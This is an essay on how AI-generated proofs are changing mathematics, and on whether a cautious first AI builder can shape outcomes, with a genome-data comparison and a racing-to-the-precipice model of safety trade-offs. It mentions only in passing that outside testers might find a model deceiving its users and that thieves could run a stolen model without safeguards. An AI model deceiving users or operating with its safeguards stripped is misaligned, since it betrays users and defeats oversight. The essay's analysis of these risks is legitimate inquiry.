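People can learn a great deal from a problem they never solve. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's last theorem when he was about eleven. He failed, but discovered that if you list the nth powers and keep taking differences between neighbours, you eventually get the same number every time. When he met the idea again in his studies, he understood it much better for having found it himself. He had started with cubes, unaware that Leonhard Euler had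 proved that case more than two centuries earlier. So a solved problem can still teach someone who doesn't look up the answer.

Having a machine that can supply the answer on request makes it harder to keep trying. Ranade (2026), in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, describes a student who came to her office the day after OpenAI's announcement and asked to talk about it because they needed "some therapy". Another said they no longer felt like making any effort. These are two students at one university, and Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, finds the tone of the mathematical community's responses generally positive and encouraging.

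A field runs out of good problems if it keeps solving them faster than it finds new ones. Suppose it has 200 good problems, and each year it finds 20 more and solves 20, so the supply stays steady. If machines raise the number solved to 70 a year, the field runs out in four years, unless the solutions suggest new problems faster than before. *Hostages* (2026) suggests that AI could let mathematicians take on harder and more central questions that they could not reach without it. It also suggests that AI systems cannot yet formulate essentially new problems, though they probably will in time. In OpenAI's October release, the model fully solved only about 6 per cent of the problems it was given, but a better model will presumably try the rest.

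Tao also fears that researchers will stop telling one another what they are working on. He says, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that even a rumour can now trigger a massive AI effort to "flatten" a problem before the original project has reached its full potential. Mathematicians have kept secrets before. In the sixteenth century, Niccolò Tartaglia revealed his method for solving cubic equations to Gerolamo Cardano only under oath, and Isaac Newton later described his calculus to Gottfried Leibniz in an anagram. Gamburd recounts that journals and academies changed this by crediting whoever published first.

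Researchers could also be open about their ideas because stealing one took a lot of work. In *Mathematicians need to act*, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology who signs as tasmin gives the example of a proof idea from their current research. Another person would need three to six months and about 70 pages to turn it into a paper, and would look bad for doing so. A leading model might do it for about $200.

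One dispute gives mathematicians a reason to be more secretive, though it doesn't prove that they are becoming so. No single company can solve this problem by holding back. If one company promises not to chase rumours and three others make no such promise, a cautious researcher will still keep quiet.

### Rewarding people for understanding

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an August essay based on a public lecture, Tao (2026) applies Goodhart's law, which is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. He argues that mathematicians could once measure progress by counting solved problems because solving a hard one usually also produced new methods, trained students and led to better textbooks. AI can produce the solution without these other benefits.

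Tao divides solving a problem into five stages. Somebody finds a proof, somebody checks it, and somebody explains it clearly. Then other mathematicians digest and accept it, and finally they work it into the standard theory of the subject, often with a better proof. AI has sped up the first two stages most. Tao expects proofs to pile up at the later stages, which he considers the slowest, and he considers the last stage the most valuable.

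He therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and organising what others have proved. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would call a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if Lean has accepted it.

*The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) makes the good objection that mathematicians come to understand a proof by working it out and writing it themselves, and that close reading is a poor substitute. If that is right, paying people to digest machine proofs will preserve less understanding than Tao hopes. Institutions would also have to change how they hire, as M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).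 He says universities have counted papers for decades, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing them.

Tao considers the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) an excellent starting point for reform. A working group published it on 2 June, after a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The group asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, take full responsibility for their results and credit the people whose ideas made those results possible. It also asks them to consider whether a smaller or non-commercial tool would do, and if not, whether protecting their values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results".

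The group wants mathematical organisations to insist on peer review, support public laboratories independent of industry, and oppose the use of authors' work as training data without consent. It asks governments to regulate AI companies and pay for public computing. It also wants companies that work with mathematicians to meet at least the standards mathematicians expect of their colleagues, and to let their staff speak openly about company policy.

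The group does not ask companies to leave famous problems alone. Its rules on credit and consent would still have helped in September, because Buckmaster would have known in advance whether OpenAI could train on his drafts. Its members admit, though, that mathematicians have no formal say in companies' decisions. Jim Portegies, who convened the group, told Scientific American that companies often keep key details private. Google DeepMind took more than a year to publish the methods behind AlphaProof, a system it announced in 2024.

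### The call to refuse

In an essay responding to OpenAI's ten results of August 2026, the student tasmin argues that the Leiden Declaration does not go far enough. Those results included a proof that a "nonsofic" group exists, which answered an important open question in group theory. tasmin urges mathematicians not to work for AI companies, even unpaid, and not to check the companies' proofs or accept free subscriptions from them. The student also considers it unethical to ask a language model to prove a new theorem until the profession has agreed on firmer rules.

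The student's main reason is that the companies depend on mathematicians for expertise and prestige, so mathematicians can bargain by withholding both. This argument was more convincing in August than it is now. OpenAI's agents produced a Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result without needing a specialist to confirm each step, and Bubeck says his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. A boycott would also face the replaceability problem, since a company needs only a few willing experts. It could still deprive the companies of prestige, especially if well-known mathematicians joined.

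In the essay, the student also answers people who say that any delay in discovery is morally bad. The student borrows three cases from Marcel Goh, a doctoral student at McGill University. A doctor has an AI tool that diagnoses twice as many patients, and more accurately. An office worker, whose job is not a matter of life and death, has one that doubles the value of a day's work. A digital artist has one that cuts a week's work to a day. Goh thinks the doctor would be wrong not to use the tool, but that this is much less clear for the other two. The student puts most pure mathematicians with the office worker and the artist, because results in pure mathematics rarely affect anyone outside the field, and concludes that they have no duty to work as fast as possible. The student makes an exception for work that might greatly improve people's lives.

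This argument is sound but limited. It is consistent with Tao's view that the Navier–Stokes answer has little direct use, and it means that a company pursuing such a theorem cannot claim a duty to hurry. But it doesn't show that mathematicians or companies have to wait, because people are free to do many things they have no duty to do.

The student objects to companies deciding for mathematicians whether to use AI in their field, not to AI in mathematics itself. If 60 per cent of the mathematicians in a field wanted to use language models on its most famous conjecture, and did so together, much as astronomers pool money for a telescope, the student would see nothing wrong with it. But a vote on this would be hard to organise and would not bind a company that had never agreed to it.

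### A proof that nobody understands

On 11 September Tao and 24 other Fields medallists declared that the aims of AI companies and mathematicians were severely misaligned. They argued that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week. Tao (2026) says in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the medallists did not consult more widely because the matter was urgent.

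Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, did not sign. He agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, but thinks mathematicians differ in what they want. Some seek understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems, and others solve problems mainly because it helps them understand. He does not want to tell the first group, which includes him, that their attitude is wrong.

The Riemann proof sharpened the disagreement. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that people should be able to understand and share a proof. An ordinary proof may have gaps and small mistakes, but it contains ideas that one expert can pass on to another, and in principle a reader can check it without trusting anyone. A machine can check a formal proof even if no person understands it. They think mathematicians should now reconsider which kind of proof is their ideal.

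They are right that Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean do not explain why the hypothesis is true. But "empty" is too strong. Anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the check, so believing the result is not like taking a stranger's word for it. The step that Alpöge credits to Claude also seems to contain an idea for people to find.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, was more hopeful about machine proofs in September, before the Riemann proof appeared. In his reply to the Fields medallists, which Proofs and Prompts published beside Doğan's, he says it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces. He points out that people already rely on proofs too long for any one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which fills thousands of pages. Nguyen's employer builds these systems, but his example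 is fair. Doğan adds that AI may learn to explain proofs as well as find them.

Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler proof shows that people can sometimes turn a bad machine proof into understanding quickly. About three weeks after the models produced their horrendous first version, Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call. But he and Alpöge had worked on the problem for a year, and they were following a plan that two other people had devised.

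OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came with 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean, and when Gamburd wrote about it soon afterwards, nobody had publicly said that they had read it all. He distinguishes a proof that nobody has read from one that nobody could read in a lifetime. He expects machines to produce the second kind before long, because developers reward them for proofs that a proof checker accepts, whether or not a person can follow them. The difference matters, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), because a machine that succeeds only by working through a huge number of cases may establish a fact without revealing any principle that explains it.

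The loss may reach beyond mathematics. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding and usefulness can't be separated, because people who lack understanding often can't work out what to ask. For example, an engineer without that understanding might get a correct answer to the wrong question and be no better off.

When a machine proves a theorem in a way that people can eventually understand, the gain is incomplete until they do, and the date when they understand the proof matters more than the date when Lean accepts it. Suppose mathematicians would have proved a theorem in three years and understood it as they went. If a machine proves it today but people need five years to digest the proof, the world gets the answer three years sooner and the understanding two years later. If people need only one year to digest it, the answer and the understanding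 both come sooner.

If specialists already have more machine proofs than they can read, a proof that arrives a month sooner may just wait longer to be read. An AI company could do more for understanding by helping people work through the proofs it has already released than by releasing the next one sooner.

### Does being overtaken wrong anyone?

Human researchers have always beaten one another to results, and usually nobody has a right to complain. On the night that Buckmaster and Alpöge released their papers, a third group released work on the Euler equations that Tao (2026) describes as completely independent. The group had used numerical methods to find a promising candidate for a breakdown, but did not yet have a proof. If that group had finished first, Buckmaster and Alpöge would have been unlucky, but the group would not have wronged them.

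Using a machine doesn't by itself change this. Buckmaster and Alpöge used language models to take Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme further than its inventors had. If overtaking someone with a machine were always wrong, they would have done the Spanish mathematicians the same wrong that OpenAI is supposed to have done them. But Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method for others to use, and Buckmaster gave them generous credit.

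In *Mathematicians need to act*, tasmin, a student, compares two scenarios. In the first, mathematicians A and B are both trying to prove a statement, and B finishes and publishes first. In the second, B asks a language model for a proof, checks it and publishes before A has finished. The student thinks mathematicians should try to avoid the second scenario, but admits having no coherent moral theory that permits the first and forbids the second.

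One reason to treat the two cases differently is how often each will happen. When overtaking someone takes months of skilled work, few people do it, and those who do usually learn something along the way. If it takes $200 and an afternoon, people will do it constantly, often without knowing that A exists. Each instance might be harmless, but together they could leave students with no problem that is safe to work on for three years. That is a good reason for the profession to adopt a rule, such as asking around before setting a model on a problem, but it does not show that B wrongs A when there is no such rule.

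A researcher has a much stronger complaint if the winner used private work without permission, broke a confidence or withheld credit. Those acts would be wrong between human rivals too. The rumour is a less clear case. OpenAI learned from it that someone might have solved a famous problem, though the two mathematicians had not chosen to announce this. Scientists often speed up when they hear that a rival is close, so acting on a rumour is hardly theft, but few rivals can respond within days by spending millions of dollars.

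People have also found decent ways to share credit when two researchers reach the same result. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent Charles Darwin an essay on the theory of natural selection, which Darwin had been working on for about twenty years without publishing. Darwin's friends presented work by both men at the same meeting. OpenAI's offer of a joint announcement was in the same spirit, whatever went wrong in the conversations that followed.

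Researchers can be badly harmed without being wronged, and that harm still counts when a builder weighs the effects of building first. It falls most heavily on people early in their careers, because a professor who loses a problem usually has others, while a doctoral student may lose most of a thesis. Buckmaster (2026), in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, says that the profession has a responsibility to protect the ideas of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers and to recognise their contributions.

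Companies can easily reduce this harm when a theorem has no urgent use. If a company learns that a student is close to finishing a proof, it can have its agents work on something else for a few months, and the delay will hurt hardly anyone. A treatment for malaria would be different, because patients could die while the company waited for the student to publish.

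## How much can the first builder shape what follows?

The gain from shaping comes from choices that the first builder's nearest rival might not have made, such as leaving a student's problem alone for a few months. Many of these choices stop mattering once the rival arrives. If a company charges a high price until a competitor offers the same thing for less four months later, it has affected prices only for those months. But if its weak safeguards let somebody release a pathogen during that time, and the competitor's safeguards would have stopped it, the pathogen remains after the competitor arrives.

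A careful builder is at a disadvantage because the effects of restraint often end when someone less restrained catches up, while a careless builder can quickly do permanent harm. To do lasting good, a careful builder has to leave behind something others keep, such as repaired software or a rule that other companies follow.

### Who gets access

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown security flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. The company restricted access to it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the organisations that could use it under Project Glasswing. Participants were to use it to secure important software, ideally before attackers had anything comparable.

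Outsiders soon narrowed the gap. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026), a paper on finding memory flaws with small models and ordinary graphics cards, mentions several reports from the same year of people reproducing Mythos's findings with public models. A flaw is easier to find once somebody has described it, so these reports don't prove that the public models were as good as Mythos. But attackers can read the same descriptions, and the restriction probably gave less protection by November than it had in April.

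Early access has lasting effects when the people who get it can make their advantage permanent. A drug company with four months' sole use of a discovery system could file patents that last twenty years, and a rival system arriving in the fifth month would not cancel them. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, the commenter kouteiheika argues that the real risk is the rich and powerful monopolising the technology behind closed doors. Glasswing's partners include several of the world's largest companies, so the worry is reasonable. But when the system finds security flaws, much of the benefit spreads to other people, because everyone who uses Microsoft's software is safer when Microsoft repairs it.

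### The genes that Celera held

The race to sequence the human genome is unusually good evidence of how a short restriction on data affects later research. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990, and in 1996 the heads of its largest laboratories agreed at a meeting in Bermuda to post their data online within 24 hours of sequencing. In 1998 a new company, Celera, led by the scientist Craig Venter, set out to sequence the whole genome within three years. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped work on the genome, while the public project continued and by 2003 had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft.

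So for up to two years, Celera was the only source for some genes. Anyone could look at its data, and academics could use them for non-commercial research. But nobody could pass the data on, and anyone who wanted to develop a product from them had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, although they knew the genes would soon be free. Venter explained that they "didn't want to wait for it."

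The economist Heidi Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, measured what happened to research on those genes. She followed 27,882 genes, including 1,682 that Celera had held for a time. For each gene, she counted the papers published from 2001 to 2009 on its links to human traits and diseases. She also recorded how firmly scientists had established any such link, and whether a laboratory offered a diagnostic test that used the gene. Her simplest comparison is between Celera's genes and those the public project sequenced in 2001.

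| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes (1,682) | Other genes sequenced in 2001 (2,851) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least a tentative link to a trait | 40% | 56% |
| A firmly established link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

If Celera's genes had done as well as the others, there would have been about 1,400 more papers and 40 more diagnostic tests. But the comparison may be unfair to Celera, because the public project had picked out some genes of known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, and left Celera with less promising ones. Scientists had published less on Celera's genes even before 2001. When Williams allowed for those earlier papers and for each gene's position in the genome, the gap in later papers fell from 0.88 per gene to 0.26, about 12 per cent of the average for all genes. The gap in diagnostic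 tests fell to 1.3 percentage points, about 22 per cent of the average.

Her next comparison avoids the problem by following the same gene over time. While Celera was the only source for a gene, scientists published 0.11 fewer papers a year on it than they did once it was free, after allowing for general trends. That is a large difference, since the average gene had only 0.24 papers a year. The number of papers rose in the first year after a gene became free and then stayed up. If researchers had only been holding back finished papers, the number would have jumped at first and then fallen.

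Finally, she compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier interest in a gene did not predict the year. The genes freed in 2003 soon attracted about as many papers a year as those freed in 2002, but scientists had linked a smaller share of them to traits, and that gap remained in 2009. These results are consistent with the idea that an extra year of restriction permanently delayed research on a gene by one year.

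Overall, Williams estimates the loss of later research and products at 20 to 30 per cent. She warns that scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have studied other genes instead, in which case total research fell by less. She does not claim that the world would have been better off without Celera, whose arrival may have hurried the public project, which moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. She compares what happened with a world in which the same genes had been free from the start, so she measures the effect of a first builder restricting a discovery rather than sharing it.

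Celera's terms discouraged both companies and academics. A company with an idea for a diagnostic test usually negotiated its licence after paying for the research, when it was in a weak position to bargain. To negotiate, it also had to tell Celera its idea, and Celera was developing its own products. One academic told Williams she was unsure whether she could share the data with her graduate students.

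### From genes to discovery systems

An AI company could cause the same trouble by offering a discovery system on terms that are vague or claim too much. Suppose it lets academics design proteins with its system but claims a share of any drug that results. Some laboratories will choose other projects, and a rival's free system eight months later will not make up the lost time. Williams's evidence suggests that the loss is permanent but doesn't grow. Eight months of restriction sets research on the affected topics back by about eight months, so even a lasting effect can be small when a rival follows soon after.

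Other features of the genome race do not apply to discovery systems. Anyone studying one of Celera's genes needed that particular sequence, whereas a scientist who can't use one discovery system may be able to use another. A published theorem is also hard to restrict, because nobody needs a licence to use it in a proof. Gene sequences did little harm, whoever had them, but a company that restricts a discovery system may be preventing attacks, and that benefit has to be weighed against the lost research.

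Celera's customers also knew that a follower would soon release everything for free. Companies that follow the leader in AI have not promised to do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept their best discovery systems in house in the autumn of 2026, so access may stay restricted even after a rival catches up.

A company can publish what its system finds, and how it finds it, without releasing the system. Anthropic described how Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, including a tool called Prove2Me that stores a plain-language description of each intermediate theorem so that agents can find and reuse it. But the agents ran on an internal research model and produced about six billion tokens, so outsiders who copy the method still need a comparable model to get the same results. Publishing the method therefore mainly helps the closest rivals, who might have worked out something similar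 within months. Releasing the model's files would help people who are years behind, and the company could never take the files back.

### Testing and security

Careful testing of one model does little to make the next company's model safe. Anthropic names the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, among the outside organisations that have tested its models. If they find that a model deceives its users, Anthropic can try to correct it, but a rival's model may have different faults. The testing has a more lasting effect if the testers learn methods that also work on the rival's model, and if the rival gives them access to it.

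Preventing theft keeps a model from thieves only until they can get something as good elsewhere. Epoch AI's estimate that open models trail the best by about three months suggests that good security often delays thieves by a few months, and perhaps longer for systems that were never released. That delay can still be valuable, because thieves could run a stolen discovery system without its safeguards and use it to build their next system sooner, much as Fuchs's information helped Moscow.

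### Spending a lead on protection

The first builder can use its lead to prepare for the dangers that followers will bring. In the first months of Project Glasswing, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Security researchers examined 1,752 of these serious flaws and found that 90.6 per cent were real.

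Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew that 629 of them, about 12 per cent, had been repaired. The company may not hear of every repair, and some of the reports may have been recent. In mid-May, Microsoft was also struggling to fix flaws fast enough, and ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes dozens of its engineers and managers meeting to discuss them. An attacker who had acquired a similar model in November could have found many of the same flaws still unrepaired.

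In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem tried to prove that certain failures cannot happen, which is a more thorough form of protection. They started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many strange inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try only some of the possible inputs, so the team took 239 tests from 123 libraries (code that many other programs share) and restated each as a claim about every input up to a certain size. Claude wrote the proofs and patched bugs it found along the way, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such verification used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software.

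EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the guarantee's limits. It covers only inputs under 64 megabytes and programs that do one thing at a time, and it relies on a simplified model of the operating system. It applies to code compiled for RISC-V, a chip design that most phones and servers don't use. The libraries may also have bugs that the tests weren't meant to catch.

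Within those limits, a proof protects just as well after a rival arrives, because it rules out the failure no matter how clever the attacker is. It loses its value when the library's maintainers change the code, and someone then has to write a proof for the new version. This protection can therefore outlast the first builder's lead, as long as someone keeps funding the proofs.

Another group might have done the same work a little later. In August, *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov et al., 2026) reported that AI agents had built similar proofs for parts of one widely used compression library. People kept control of the specifications, and one component took 1,595 agent sessions. Anthropic was therefore not the only group with the idea, but covering 123 libraries in a few weeks was a much larger undertaking.

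The project's benefit also has to be weighed against the danger that made it necessary. Anthropic introduces the project by saying that AI can now easily find and exploit software bugs. Anthropic's own models are among those that can, so the company used part of its lead to repair damage it had helped make possible.

### Customs and laws

The first builders can have their most lasting influence through the customs that others adopt, though customs work best on people who want something from those who uphold them. The Bermuda agreement replaced an American policy that had given laboratories six months to release their data, and it became a model for later genome projects. Laboratories that broke it could expect difficulty getting their next grant. Celera, which was privately funded, didn't need the grants and never followed the rule.

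Publishing safety policies has become a custom of this kind among AI companies. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of promises about the precautions it would take before building or releasing more dangerous models. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish one. This may be the best example of a cautious company changing what its rivals do. But METR was already promoting such policies in 2023, and the British government was asking companies to publish their safety plans, so the custom might have begun without Anthropic.

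A company with influence over lawmakers can also use it to resist stricter laws. In 2025 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, criticised the RAISE bill for vague definitions and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and warned that it could impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations. Alex Bores, who wrote the bill, called parts of this misleading. He said the bill covered only companies spending over $100 million on the computing for a final training run, and that courts reserve maximum fines for severe violations. Clark may have been right about the definitions, but a cautious company may not always push for stricter laws, and any change it wins in a statute will apply to its rivals for years.

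### The case for a cautious builder at the front

Anthropic describes its position as a "calculated bet", in a passage that kouteiheika quotes to mock it. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. The older chemist gives George the same advice, but in Anthropic's case the careless rival keeps working. The company therefore has to show that it can do something at the frontier that it could not do from a few months behind.

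The first builder could plausibly shape what follows in several ways. Researchers can study the newest dangers only if they have the newest models, and officials listen to people who build them. A leading company that takes a precaution and still makes money also shows that the precaution is affordable, which makes it harder for rivals to refuse. Most of these advantages would be weaker for a company six months behind but would not disappear. Academics, for example, learned a good deal from studying older models for years.

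Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about the risk of AI systems seeking power, made a more troubled case in a November 2025 essay about why he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. He thought AI had at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thought that Anthropic was subject to the pressures of the race, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He concluded that he could still do enough good there to outweigh these objections.

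This is a better argument for joining a company than for founding one, because Carlsmith could assume that Anthropic would build its models with or without him and ask whether he could improve them, while the company can't treat its own existence as given in the same way. He also had other choices, such as campaigning for a treaty to restrain every builder, and as a well-known philosopher he might have done a lot of good that way. If users move to a rival's model after a year, a better character for Claude will have a lasting effect only if the rival has copied it.

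Some defenders compare the cautious builder to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation because the patient will probably die without it. The comparison shows how creating one risk to reduce another can be right. But a surgeon asks the patient first, and nobody has asked the public whether it accepts the risks of these systems. The surgeon also has good evidence of what will happen without the operation, while a builder relies on its own guess about what its rivals will do.

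### The case against

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and concluded that the company is "not a safe AI company". The signatories include the Fields medallists Peter Scholze and James Maynard, and Christopher Kutz, a philosopher who argues that people are accountable for joint projects. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

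According to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that organised the statement, supported it by charging that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The Center's own announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), contrasts the company's safety branding with what it calls a reckless attempt to build self-improving AI and consolidate power.

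The charges are serious, but they don't directly address the case for a cautious builder, because a company can be unsafe and still be safer than the one that would take its place. The signatories probably wouldn't agree on a better alternative. They include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Joep Meindertsma, who founded a campaign to pause it. The statement is a stronger argument against trusting Anthropic because of its reputation.

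Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy bears more directly on whether a cautious builder stays cautious. The company withdrew its promise not to release potentially unsafe models. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the new text as a plan to keep pace with rivals even when a release would be unsafe, and to put safety first only when Anthropic is in the lead. He adds that the company could change its mind about that too.

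If he is right, the policy offers least when rivals are close. Amodei himself says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom be far enough ahead for the remaining promise to apply. The company did delay a training run by at least six weeks in November, so it can apparently act cautiously without a promise. But outsiders can't base plans on caution that the company is free to abandon. A harsher critic, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, says Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety", and that its policies always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm chatbots already do.

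Critics argue that competition causes such changes. To stay at the front, a company needs enormous sums for chips and staff, and it can raise them only if its models are competitive. A company that gives up too much for safety falls behind and loses its influence. Those that remain at the front will tend to resemble one another, whatever their founders wanted. Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks, so it now has many more shareholders to satisfy. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a critic who thinks fundraising and competition already influence Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safeguards do.

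Jacob Coxon did research at both Anthropic and OpenAI over three years. Fortune (2026) reports that when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. He is one person, and people who resign in protest are not typical employees, but he could compare the two companies from the inside.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives evidence on both sides. The institute's reviewers gave failing marks to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral but not to the other companies, so the companies do differ, at least in what they disclose and promise. But xAI fell from fourth place to seventh while Meta rose from sixth to fourth, which suggests that a company's present record is a weak guide to how it will behave a year or two later. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta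 had all banned military uses and then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Since these companies have different reputations but gave up the same rule within two years, they were probably responding to the same pressures.

### What would show that the builder mattered?

A company's mission statement is poor evidence that the company changed anything. A good outcome is also poor evidence, because another builder might have produced the same one. Heidi Williams had much better evidence from gene sequencing. Two builders were sequencing genes at the same time, and which one reached a given gene first was partly chance. She could then see what scientists did with each gene for years afterwards.

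Few comparisons in AI are as clean as that one. In the 3-SAT case, OpenAI and Anthropic behaved much alike and published within hours of each other. A result with dangerous uses would be a better test, because the companies would have more reason to behave differently.

The rewritten policy makes it possible to test, within one company, whether the old promises constrained Anthropic. If they did, its testing should have become shorter or its releases riskier after February 2026, compared with those of companies whose policies stayed the same. If nothing changed, either the promises had little effect or the company's habits did not depend on them. Outside testers who had worked with several companies before and after the change could help settle this.

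We learn more about a company from decisions that require it to give something up. Suppose two companies find the same weakness in their models, and dated records show that one delayed its release for two months while the other went ahead. That would be good evidence that the companies differ. To show that the difference mattered to anyone else, an investigator would also have to find a harm that the delay prevented and that did not happen anyway when the other company released its model.

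A researcher could count the crashes and security flaws that people find over the next few years in the 123 libraries Claude verified and in similar ones it did not. Claude may have succeeded mainly with the simpler code, just as Celera ended up with the less promising genes. Anthropic is publishing its specifications for the tests it could not prove, which should help the researcher allow for this. A large difference would show that the proofs protected people. To credit Anthropic with more than an early start, the researcher would also need to know whether OpenAI or Google had planned to do the same work and when.

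## What does one builder's decision do to the others?

A company's decision can also make its rivals hurry or slow down. If one company announces a discovery system and two others each cut a month of testing in response, the lost testing may matter more than anything the first company does with its system. Nobody can observe how the rivals would have behaved otherwise, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models, with a little from experiments.

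### A race in which caution costs time

Many later models of AI races build on one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the race has four steps:

1. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions).
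3. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety, builds its AI first.
4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works safely. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. With an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and with an enmity of 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

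Suppose there are two teams, enmity and µ are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both start with a safety of 0.9, which means a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If one team lowers its safety to 0.89, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.9 to it, so it gains about 0.009. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly riskier, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.005. The team still gains overall, and the other team has the same reason to cut its own safety. Both keep cutting until their safety reaches 0.5, where the gain from a further cut equals the loss. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent, and each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.45 to 0.25.

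For teams that know nothing about capabilities, the general rule is:

*safety = µ ÷ (enmity × number of teams), up to a maximum of 1*

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. They produce these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
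| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, meaning that capability matters much more to winning than skipping precautions does. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Less enmity between teams makes the race safer. So does a higher µ, because teams then gain less by skipping precautions.

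The race is more dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities than when they don't. If they do, the most capable team always wins, and its safety equals its lead divided by its enmity. With an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.6 has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and one that leads by 0.1 has a 90 per cent chance. So the race is most dangerous when the rivals are close, which is also when a builder can best argue that others would soon build the system anyway.

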